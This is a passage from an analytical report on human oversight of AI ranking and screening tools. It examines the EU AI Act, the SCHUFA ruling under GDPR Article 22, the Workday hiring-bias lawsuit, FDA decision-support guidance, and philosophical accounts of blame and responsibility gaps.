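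It is less clear what Article 14 does for applicants whom the software removes. The right to reverse an output is of little use to a recruiter who doesn't know these applicants exist. A regulator could reasonably hold that she can't monitor a filter without seeing some of the applicants it removes, but lawmakers didn't make this explicit. Sterz and colleagues note a related gap: the article covers interpreting a system's output but never mentions its input, which for a ranked list includes everyone who applied.

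The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Lawmakers set no minimum time per case. A regulator could decide that a reviewer with 500 cases a day lacks support, but the organisation could point to the next paragraph, which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures (full text in an unofficial copy of *Article 26*).

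For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Even when two people check a match, the same resemblance can mislead both.

The amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Data-protection law already requires meaningful human involvement in some decisions.

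Once the duties apply, regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily settle this. An inspector can check in a minute whether a stop button works, but has to observe many decisions to learn whether people use it when they should.

Discrimination adds a difficulty because people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a recruiter would be bound by the provider's idea of fairness. If her employer has a different one, the same decision could look like good oversight under one idea and automation bias under the other. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove in court that automation bias occurred.

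### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks such rules can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. By his account, most research suggests that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that because the policies assume people can, governments feel safe adopting tools that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

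Green gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court upheld a man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If the score is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and then the court must ask whether the score is good enough to do so.

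He makes a similar objection to policies that expect people to overrule a system often. If officials trust a system so little, they should improve it or stop using it. More overruling can also do harm. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has raised the number of people in jail.

According to Green, oversight rules also shift blame onto front-line staff, although managers and software companies made the more important decisions. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and the companies behind the software blamed its users. The investigation was poor, but the department's leaders had chosen to use face recognition and had set the rules for what officers could do with a match.

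Green's second flaw depends heavily on his first. If overseers catch many mistakes, officials who rely on them have good reason to be confident. Green himself cites an evaluation of child-welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overruled many of its errors, and the later Jobindex study also found that people improved on their software's suggestions. The claim that oversight doesn't work is therefore too strong. Green's claim that governments assume it works without checking is better supported. He adds that even perfect oversight wouldn't justify a tool that was wrong to use, which he believes is true of police face recognition.

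He doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which a public agency must first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must show by experiment that people can provide it, testing members of the public first and then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results.

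The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* similarly argues that EU law should make tests compulsory. It reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This is a reason to test overseers before a system goes into use rather than count on them to improve with practice.

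Tests need to be fairly large to show how often recruiters catch errors. If an employer plants 20 errors and its recruiters catch ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the employer waited for real errors instead, and the software made a serious one in 1% of its lists, the employer would need about 2,000 lists to collect 20. A provider could run larger tests on behalf of all its customers, but the results might not apply to each of them, because recruiters who do well with 20 lists a day may do badly with 200.

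In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that even a good test of one person with one system would miss much of what makes oversight work. On her "relational" account, people's ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. She worries that an AI system's apparent certainty discourages professionals from asking each other for advice.

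One of the recruiter's colleagues might recall a successful employee whom the software had ranked low. The provider's engineers could explain that the software marks down gaps in employment, and a rejected applicant could explain why she had one. Banks draws on sociology and studies of professional work but doesn't measure whether such contact leads people to catch more errors. An employer could test this by having some recruiters discuss a sample of low-ranked applicants with a colleague while others review the same sample alone.

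## When does the law treat the ranking itself as the decision?

If only the recruiter's choice counts as the decision, legal duties fall mainly on her employer, and the company that built the software can say it just supplied information. If the ranking also counts as a decision, some of those duties can fall on the software company. This may determine whether anyone has to tell the applicant ranked 57th why she came so low, because the software company knows the reason and the recruiter doesn't.

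The EU's highest court has considered how heavily customers rely on a company's scores. In an American lawsuit over hiring software, a central question is whether employers handed part of their hiring to the vendor. American medical regulators consider whether a doctor can check the reasons for the software's output.

### A loan refused after a bad score

A lender turned down a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

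OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

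In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges answered yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They went through three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **It must be solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
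- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loan applicants with low scores "in almost all cases".

The judges applied the "solely automated" condition to the score rather than to the loan decision. Even if a bank employee had read OQ's application and signed the refusal herself, the score would still have been solely automated, because she had no part in calculating it. SCHUFA therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 just because the bank made the final decision.

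The judges also worried about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to give. Two companies could then avoid the law by having one calculate the score and the other refuse the loan.

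When a score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, based on her explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law that includes safeguards. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid authorisation, as the National Law Review explains. That court already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

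### From one score to a list of 200

The judgment concerns a credit score, but much of its reasoning would apply to recruitment. The GDPR's introductory text gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers, and the regulation's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's performance at work. Software that removes applicants before the recruiter opens her list seems to fit that example directly. If nobody looks at the applicants it removes, there is no later human decision to argue over.

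Applicants who do appear on the list are a harder case. Unlike a credit score, a rank depends on who else applied, and the software company could argue that its ranking is only a suggested reading order. That is a fair description for the top ten, because the recruiter read their CVs and compared them herself. It is much less convincing for number 57, because no one opened her application and her rank was the only thing about her that affected the outcome. A court that followed the SCHUFA reasoning could treat the list as advice about the top ten and as something close to a decision about the other 190, though the SCHUFA judges did not consider lists.

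Even then, the duties might not apply to the software company. SCHUFA was a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how personal data is used. A company that sells hiring software may only process applications on the employer's instructions. The employer would then probably be the controller of both the ranking and the hire. Treating the ranking as a decision would still help the applicant, because the employer could no longer answer every complaint by saying that the recruiter made the decision. But she would have to ask the employer for an explanation that it might not be able to give, which is part of the problem the judges wanted to prevent.

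Article 22 protects people whom software evaluates, so it doesn't cover a ranked list of cars or web pages, however closely people follow the list. Someone who buys the wrong car on an AI assistant's advice would have to rely on a different law.

### How to prove that an employer "draws strongly" on a ranking

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the bank's behaviour. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had proposed that the lender must draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. One refusal would presumably not establish a consistent practice. It also seems that the same score could be a decision when one bank receives it and only information when another does, and the company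 that calculates it may not know which.

The judges were persuaded by the finding that a bad score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A similar finding would prove very little in hiring, because when 200 people apply for one post, 99.5% of them will be rejected whatever the recruiter does with the ranking. Suppose an employer fills 100 such posts. The table compares recruiters who mostly hire from the top ten with recruiters who ignore the ranking.

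| Rank | Applications | Hired, ranking followed | Rejected, ranking followed | Hired, ranking ignored | Rejected, ranking ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 90 | 91% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 11–200 | 19,000 | 10 | 99.95% | 95 | 99.5% |

Low-ranked applicants almost always fail in both cases, so the useful evidence is the difference between the rows. When recruiters follow the ranking, an applicant in the top ten is about 170 times as likely to get the job as one ranked lower.

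The software's accuracy would not by itself be a defence for the employer, because the judges asked about reliance, not over-reliance. A bank that refuses people with low scores because those scores are usually right still draws strongly on them. The employer could also argue that its recruiters would have picked the same people without the software. If they really do reach the same view independently, the ranking may not have played the "determining role" that the judges described.

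To separate the two, a court would need to know what happens without the ranking. In the Japanese diagnosis trial, for example, physicians who never saw the AI's list still made diagnoses that were on it more than half the time.

An employer's own records might be more revealing. If they show that recruiters rarely open an application below tenth place, the employer can't claim that its recruiters formed an independent view of the people ranked lower. An employer could also withhold the ranking for some vacancies, or shuffle it as the Cornell researchers did with Google's results, and see whether its hires follow the new order. The evidence from Jobindex in Denmark suggests that recruiters there made their own decisions, since they could ignore the recommended candidates and often searched the database themselves.

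The judges did not set a percentage. "Almost all cases" was enough, and they had no reason to decide whether 80% or 60% would also be enough. A software company with hundreds of customers would probably have some above any threshold and some below it.

### How much human involvement is enough?

Even when Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. The introductory text adds a right to an explanation. Neither specifies how long the reviewer must spend or what the reviewer must look at.

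The criminal-case experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests that she should read OQ's file and write down her view before looking at the score, though the score could still sway her.

A review of number 57's application would also have to include some of the applications the recruiter read. Her CV alone might show that she could do the job, but not whether she should have ranked above the person in tenth place.

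Employers have an incentive to add a quick human sign-off so they can say a decision wasn't solely automated. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the sign-off is less useful to whoever produces the score, because a signature at the end doesn't change how the software calculated it. A reviewer's involvement matters under that reasoning if it makes the score less decisive. A workable definition of "meaningful" involvement is therefore that the reviewer looks at evidence beyond the score and that what she finds can change the outcome.

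It is hard to verify from outcomes alone whether a reviewer has assessed each case. A reviewer who studies every case and agrees with an excellent system will produce the same outcomes as one who accepts every recommendation without checking it.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, proposed changing Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision that meets the article's conditions even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, regarded the proposal as a weakening of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained the proposal, though that draft is not final law. By June 2026, negotiators had agreed on the package's AI half, but its two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus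 Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The proposal concerned when companies may automate a decision, not whether a score counts as one.

### The software company as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large American provider of human resources software, rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and never received an offer. Some rejections came within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

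Mobley's main claim is "disparate impact", which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it to. The federal laws he relied on apply to employers, and Workday was not going to employ him, so he argued that it acted as the employers' agent. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed on this theory. According to the law firm Akin, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates. Another law firm, Maynard Nexsen, explains that such an agent counts as an "employer" under the federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination.

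The agency theory treats rejecting and advancing candidates as part of an employer's job, which the employer can delegate, so a court can apply it without finding that Workday hired anyone. On this view, the recruiter may have chosen the candidate ranked second while Workday, acting for the employer, rejected the one ranked 57th. However, a judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the claims would succeed, so Mobley still has to prove that employers delegated any of this work.

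Workday denies the claim. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," the company said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. SCHUFA made much the same argument about banks. Workday also says its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

Lin strengthened the case against Workday in June 2026 by letting claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf. If the applicants prove their case, Workday could therefore be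 liable without a court first finding against each employer.

Lin also allowed one applicant to argue that the tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and use them to screen people out. The invented applicant whom the software marked down for a gap in employment is a similar case. A recruiter would find this hard to catch, because a CV with a gap doesn't show how many places the applicant dropped in the ranking because of it.

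### Can one ranking have one effect?

Much now depends on whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action for age discrimination claims, and more than 15,000 people have joined. She wrote that the applicants were alike in the way that mattered because they allegedly had to compete "on unequal footing", according to People of Color in Tech (2026). In September 2026, the applicants asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The classes would include people the tools ranked or scored as well as those they rejected, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

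Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to undo the age group as well. In a brief quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case covers three tools. One compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advert, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Workday says that each customer sets up the tools differently, that most never used the skills comparison, and that there is no proof its tools assessed most of the applications at issue.

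This is a serious argument, because the harm a low rank does depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads. Suppose a biased tool moves an older applicant from 7th place to 57th. She loses any chance of the job at an employer whose recruiters read only ten applications. At another employer, where they read all 200, the move may do her little or no harm, though her rank could still affect how they read her CV. Workday can say that no single answer covers both employers.

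The applicants can reply that she was placed lower at both, and that the recruiter did not choose this. That reply is persuasive if the legal wrong is being ranked unfairly, but less so if it is losing a job because of the ranking. SCHUFA's opponents had an easier task because the Wiesbaden court had already found that banks nearly always refused people with low scores. A class of people who applied to hundreds of employers would need evidence of a pattern across many of those employers, such as records of how far down the rankings recruiters read.

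Lin has not ruled on either request, and a hearing on the wider classes is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Such private lawsuits have become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. One of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had earlier supported Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

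### Two lists of treatments

In American medicine, the legal question is whether software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and its maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

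Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, so the AI tools in the mammography studies would not qualify. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

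A prioritised list of options can meet these criteria, but being a list is not enough to meet them. The FDA gives two examples of ranked treatment lists that are based on a database of clinical studies and are not meant for urgent decisions.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies available | Yes | No |
| Shows which studies best match the patient | Yes | No |
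| Shows warnings from the drug labels | Yes | No |
| Regulated as a device | No | Yes |

The recruiter's list would fail this standard because she can't see why the software ranked one applicant above another. The FDA's approach gives software companies a reason to show their evidence.

But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor do, not what doctors do with it. Suppose the cancer list contains five drugs, each supported by three studies, and each study takes ten minutes to read. A doctor would need two and a half hours to review the full basis. The FDA tries to limit this problem by asking developers to summarize each study briefly and present the most relevant information first, and it says some developers may need to test their product with users. Tests that included lists with a mistake would show whether doctors can find it in the time they have.

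Software for urgent decisions always fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may avoid regulation, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours will not. A sepsis alarm is regulated as a device for the same reason. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, which the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports.

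### Is a list safer than a single answer?

The FDA used to require more than one option. In its 2022 guidance, it said that automation bias may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output" than when it gives a list. The 2026 guidance omits that statement. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other requirements.

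This changes the law less than it may seem. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute, so software that gives a single recommendation still fails the test and its maker depends on the agency's tolerance. King & Spalding had argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the 2022 version of the guidance went beyond the statute, which refers only to software that supports or provides recommendations.

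According to Frier Levitt, critics also objected on practical grounds that the old rule made developers build artificial choices into their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. They had a point, because adding four implausible treatments to the right one gives a doctor more to read without giving her a real alternative.

The experiments don't show that lists are safe, either, since physicians in the Japanese trial seem to have done worse with a list that lacked the right diagnosis than with no list. A list may even reassure a doctor more than a single suggestion, because ten possibilities can look like all of them. But the Japanese trial tested only lists, and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested only single suggestions, so they don't show which misleads doctors more. The FDA's old preference for lists was plausible, but these experiments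 don't test it.

The new exception has its own weakness because somebody has to decide when only one option is appropriate, and Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined the term. In one of the agency's examples, software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", and in practice the software itself will often estimate that probability. Suppose it hides the alternatives whenever it puts their combined chance below 5%. Even if its estimates are accurate, the right diagnosis could be among the hidden ones in up to 50 of every 1,000 such cases. If it is overconfident, the right diagnosis will be hidden more often, and the doctor will see no alternatives in the cases where she needs them.

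A developer could reduce this risk by showing the leading diagnosis with the findings that count against it and the alternatives the system left out. The doctor would still get a clear recommendation and would have something specific to check.

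## Who is to blame when the user made the last choice?

A court can treat a ranking as a decision, or make a company pay for the ranking's effects, without finding that anyone behaved badly. Blame, however, depends on two conditions, usually called control and knowledge. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives a standard version of them, in which a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

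### How automation bias affects control and knowledge

Automation bias doesn't force the recruiter to follow the software, so she still seems to control each choice. Nothing stopped her from opening application number 57. But she has less control over the bias itself. The British mammogram readers could have searched the images as thoroughly with an AI tool as without it. With the tool, they overlooked more of the cancers it hadn't marked, though presumably none of them decided to search less.

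The bias does more damage to the user's knowledge. The recruiter can know every line of a CV and still not realize that its high rank made her read it generously. Asking herself whether she checked may not help, since the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues "remembered" confirming evidence that had never been there.

These facts support an argument for blaming her less. If most competent people in her position would have made the same mistake, making it doesn't show that she was careless. She couldn't correct a distortion she didn't notice, and her employer could have foreseen it.

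The argument combines the bias's predictability with the difficulty of noticing it, but only the difficulty makes the recruiter less to blame. Speeding is predictable too, and that doesn't excuse it. But a driver can look at the speedometer, while the recruiter may have no way to tell that the ranking has influenced her. The bias's predictability gives her employer a share of the blame without reducing hers.

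The main argument for blaming the user is that she may have made an earlier mistake that she could have noticed. A driver who sets off knowing she is exhausted is to blame if she falls asleep and crashes. Philosophers call this "tracing" because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. In the same way, a recruiter who knows about automation bias and skips an easy check is to blame for skipping it.

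But a person who has been warned about automation bias, like many of the volunteers tested by Vicente and Matute, may still not see which suggestions are wrong. An employer therefore can't shift the blame to the recruiter just by sending her on a course about the bias.

Tracing also requires that the check be easy and likely to catch the mistake. Checking the second-ranked applicant would have met this condition if his CV clearly showed that he lacked a required licence, since comparing it with the job requirements would have taken a minute.

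There was no such check for number 57. Reading all the remaining applications would have taken more than a working day, and ten chosen at random would have had about a 5% chance of including hers. We can blame the recruiter for not looking further down the list, but this applicant would almost certainly have lost out anyway.

A recruiter is easier to blame for a long-standing habit of relying on the software's ranking than for a single choice. If the software often ranked strong applicants too low, she would probably find out by reading ten randomly chosen applications for each of several vacancies. If she had time to do this and never did, she would be to blame for not discovering the problem, but if she had no time, most of the blame would belong to whoever set her workload.

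### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

Matthias argues that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But neither can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after delivery. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this because the system had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

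A ranked list seems to avoid the responsibility gap because a person always makes a choice. Matthias considers a similar solution in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But he writes that "nobody would need the machine in the first place" if every machine could have an expert, since the software is meant for places without one.

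That goes too far, because experts can work better with a tool than without one, as the pathologists did on average. But it describes the recruiter's position well. Her employer bought the software so that nobody would have to read 200 applications, and she can't fully verify the ranking without reading them.

Matthias is less convincing when he says unpredictability clears the manufacturer of responsibility. He rejects the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. But people are often responsible for risks whose victims they can't name in advance. A provider can't predict every applicant its software will rank too low, but it can test how often this happens and to what kinds of people. If it sets the software to mark down gaps in employment, it can easily foresee that people who took time off to care for a parent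 will rank lower.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps, and that non-learning systems can cause them too. The last column of the table applies their categories to hiring.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed for harm | Everyone who contributed to a bad ranking has a good excuse |
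| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The recruiter can't tell an applicant why she came 57th |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | A city council hires with software whose maker keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The provider leaves fairness to the employer, who leaves it to the provider |

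The culpability gap is the least convincing of the four gaps in the recruiter's case. Somebody decided to mark down applicants for gaps in employment, somebody bought the software, and somebody gave her one afternoon for 200 applications. At least one of them is to blame unless they all had good excuses.

The gap in moral accountability is much more likely. The recruiter doesn't know why the software ranked number 57 so low, and the engineers who know will probably never speak to the applicant. If they had to explain the ranking to her, it might become clear who was at fault. The employer could narrow the gap in active responsibility by making one named person responsible for checking the applicants the software ranks low, and giving that person time to do it.

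*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Problems of knowledge are worth separating from problems of control when people act on ranked results. An investigator may be unable to find out who caused a low rank even though someone is responsible for it. Or everyone may know whom the employer holds responsible, but that person may have had no power to change the ranking.

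### Accepting a gap, or filling it in advance

Some philosophers accept that AI can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, but don't regard this as a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on similar terms if the technology reduces the total risk and its makers keep the risk to each person as low as technically feasible.

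Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers have standards for building a bridge with reasonable care, but it is still unclear whether we can set comparable standards for AI. Failures in ranked lists are also harder to notice than a bridge collapse, because when the software ranks a good applicant low, usually no one realises that the system failed. An employer may think its precautions are adequate only because it has never counted these failures.

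Another way to fill the gap is to have people take on responsibility before anything goes wrong. Matthias notes that an operator who starts a machine according to its instructions signals that she accepts responsibility for it. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose "shared responsibilization" for medical AI whose workings are opaque.

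Someone who accepts responsibility in advance can more readily be held accountable for what happens than blamed for it. A ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep, because that is part of being in command. This ensures that somebody has to explain what happened and put it right. But if he left a competent officer in charge and took every sensible precaution, he is not to blame.

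Who takes responsibility also matters. A head of recruitment who accepts responsibility for the ranking can change its settings or cancel the contract. If the recruiter instead has to tick a box accepting full responsibility for every shortlist, she has no more control than before, but her employer has a document to use against her.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can wrongly fall on a person who had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame and the system's reputation is protected, whether by accident or on purpose.

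One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from readings for another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

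Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. The commission also found systemic problems and called for better control rooms. According to Elish, a clogged pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

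Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that people who blamed operator error overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had made that error likely. The recruiter is in a similar position when she takes a low rank as evidence that an applicant is weak. Her inference is reasonable if the ranking is good, but she has no indicator that shows when it isn't.

Elish's thesis would be weaker if investigators and journalists usually blamed manufacturers or managers, even when an operator acted last. It would also be weaker if the operators they blamed had good information and a real chance to prevent the harm, because then the blame would not be misplaced.

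Elish gives a counterexample in which the machine was blamed rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had triggered the fault by quickly typing an incorrect series of commands, yet a *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a computer mistake. Elish points out that investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. The technicians also could not have known about the malfunction, except from patients who complained of pain.

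Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. This makes her thesis easier to test, but she developed it from a few famous cases, which can't show how often blame is misplaced. A better test would compare each party's control with the blame it received in every accident of one kind.

The cases in policing and hiring are mixed. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, the software companies blamed their users, but the city of Detroit paid. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday rather than the people who had turned him down.

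Elish's account also seems to fit errors of commission better than errors of omission. A wrongful arrest has a known victim and an officer's name on the paperwork, so someone is convenient to blame. Nobody is likely to blame the recruiter for passing over the candidate ranked 57th, because nobody knows that she made a mistake.

### Can the system itself be responsible?

People who say "the AI did it" may only mean that the AI caused the outcome, much as they might blame a storm for a power cut. Moral responsibility requires more. On the accounts Matthias describes, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or must be someone others can rightly resent, thank, criticise or praise.

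A formula that sorts applicants by score has no intentions to explain. A language model can write an explanation, but the text may not describe what produced the ranking. Neither has money, liberty or a career to lose, so it is hard to see how either could be punished. The provider can retrain or withdraw the system, but that is closer to a repair than a punishment, and the provider bears the cost.

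Some philosophers are more open to the idea that machines can be responsible. Gunkel (2017) identifies three ways to assign responsibility when machines are involved. "Instrumentalism 2.0" treats machines as tools, "machine ethics" allows that machines might have moral responsibilities, and "hybrid responsibility" spreads responsibility across people and machines.

Someone who favours the second or third view could say that the usual standard is too strict. As Matthias notes, we can't observe other people's minds directly either, so we infer what they know and intend from their behaviour. If a system gave reasons that reliably predicted its later behaviour, and changed that behaviour in response to criticism, it would be doing much of what we expect of a responsible person.

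Another question is whether it would make sense to be angry at such a system. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) observes that it is inappropriate to be angry at a car for breaking down, and asks whether the same is true of AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that how much attitudes like anger matter is a key unresolved question in the debate about responsibility gaps, and that theorists of responsibility were arguing about it long before AI.

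The case for machine responsibility is weak for a ranked list, though it may be stronger for a system that can discuss its reasons and act on them. A defender of machine responsibility could also point out that we blame companies, which have no feelings. But a company has assets to lose and employees who can explain and change what it does, while hiring software has no assets or employees except those of the companies that make and use it.

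Even if the software deserved some blame, the provider would not necessarily deserve less, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide up. Two people who push a car off a cliff together can both be fully to blame. When an employer says that the AI rejected an applicant, we still need to ask why. The provider should explain a rule about gaps in employment if it built the rule in, and the employer should explain it if it switched the rule on or ignored a warning about it.

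### Whom do people blame?

People's judgements about blame affect how juries decide and how users and companies behave, even though they don't settle who deserves blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the first study, with 786 participants, each car had a main driver and a second driver who was meant to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

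When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. The results differed when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. The table gives the average ratings out of 100 for these cases, taken from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper.

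| Main driver / second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 74 | 74 |
| Human / machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine / human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine / machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row is closest to a ranked list, because the machine acts first and a person is supposed to correct it. Participants blamed the machine less when a human supervised it than when another machine did (57 versus 68). They blamed the human supervisor about as much for failing to correct a machine as for failing to correct another human (73 and 74). This supports only part of Elish's thesis, because having a human supervisor reduced the blame on the machine, but the supervisor didn't receive extra blame.

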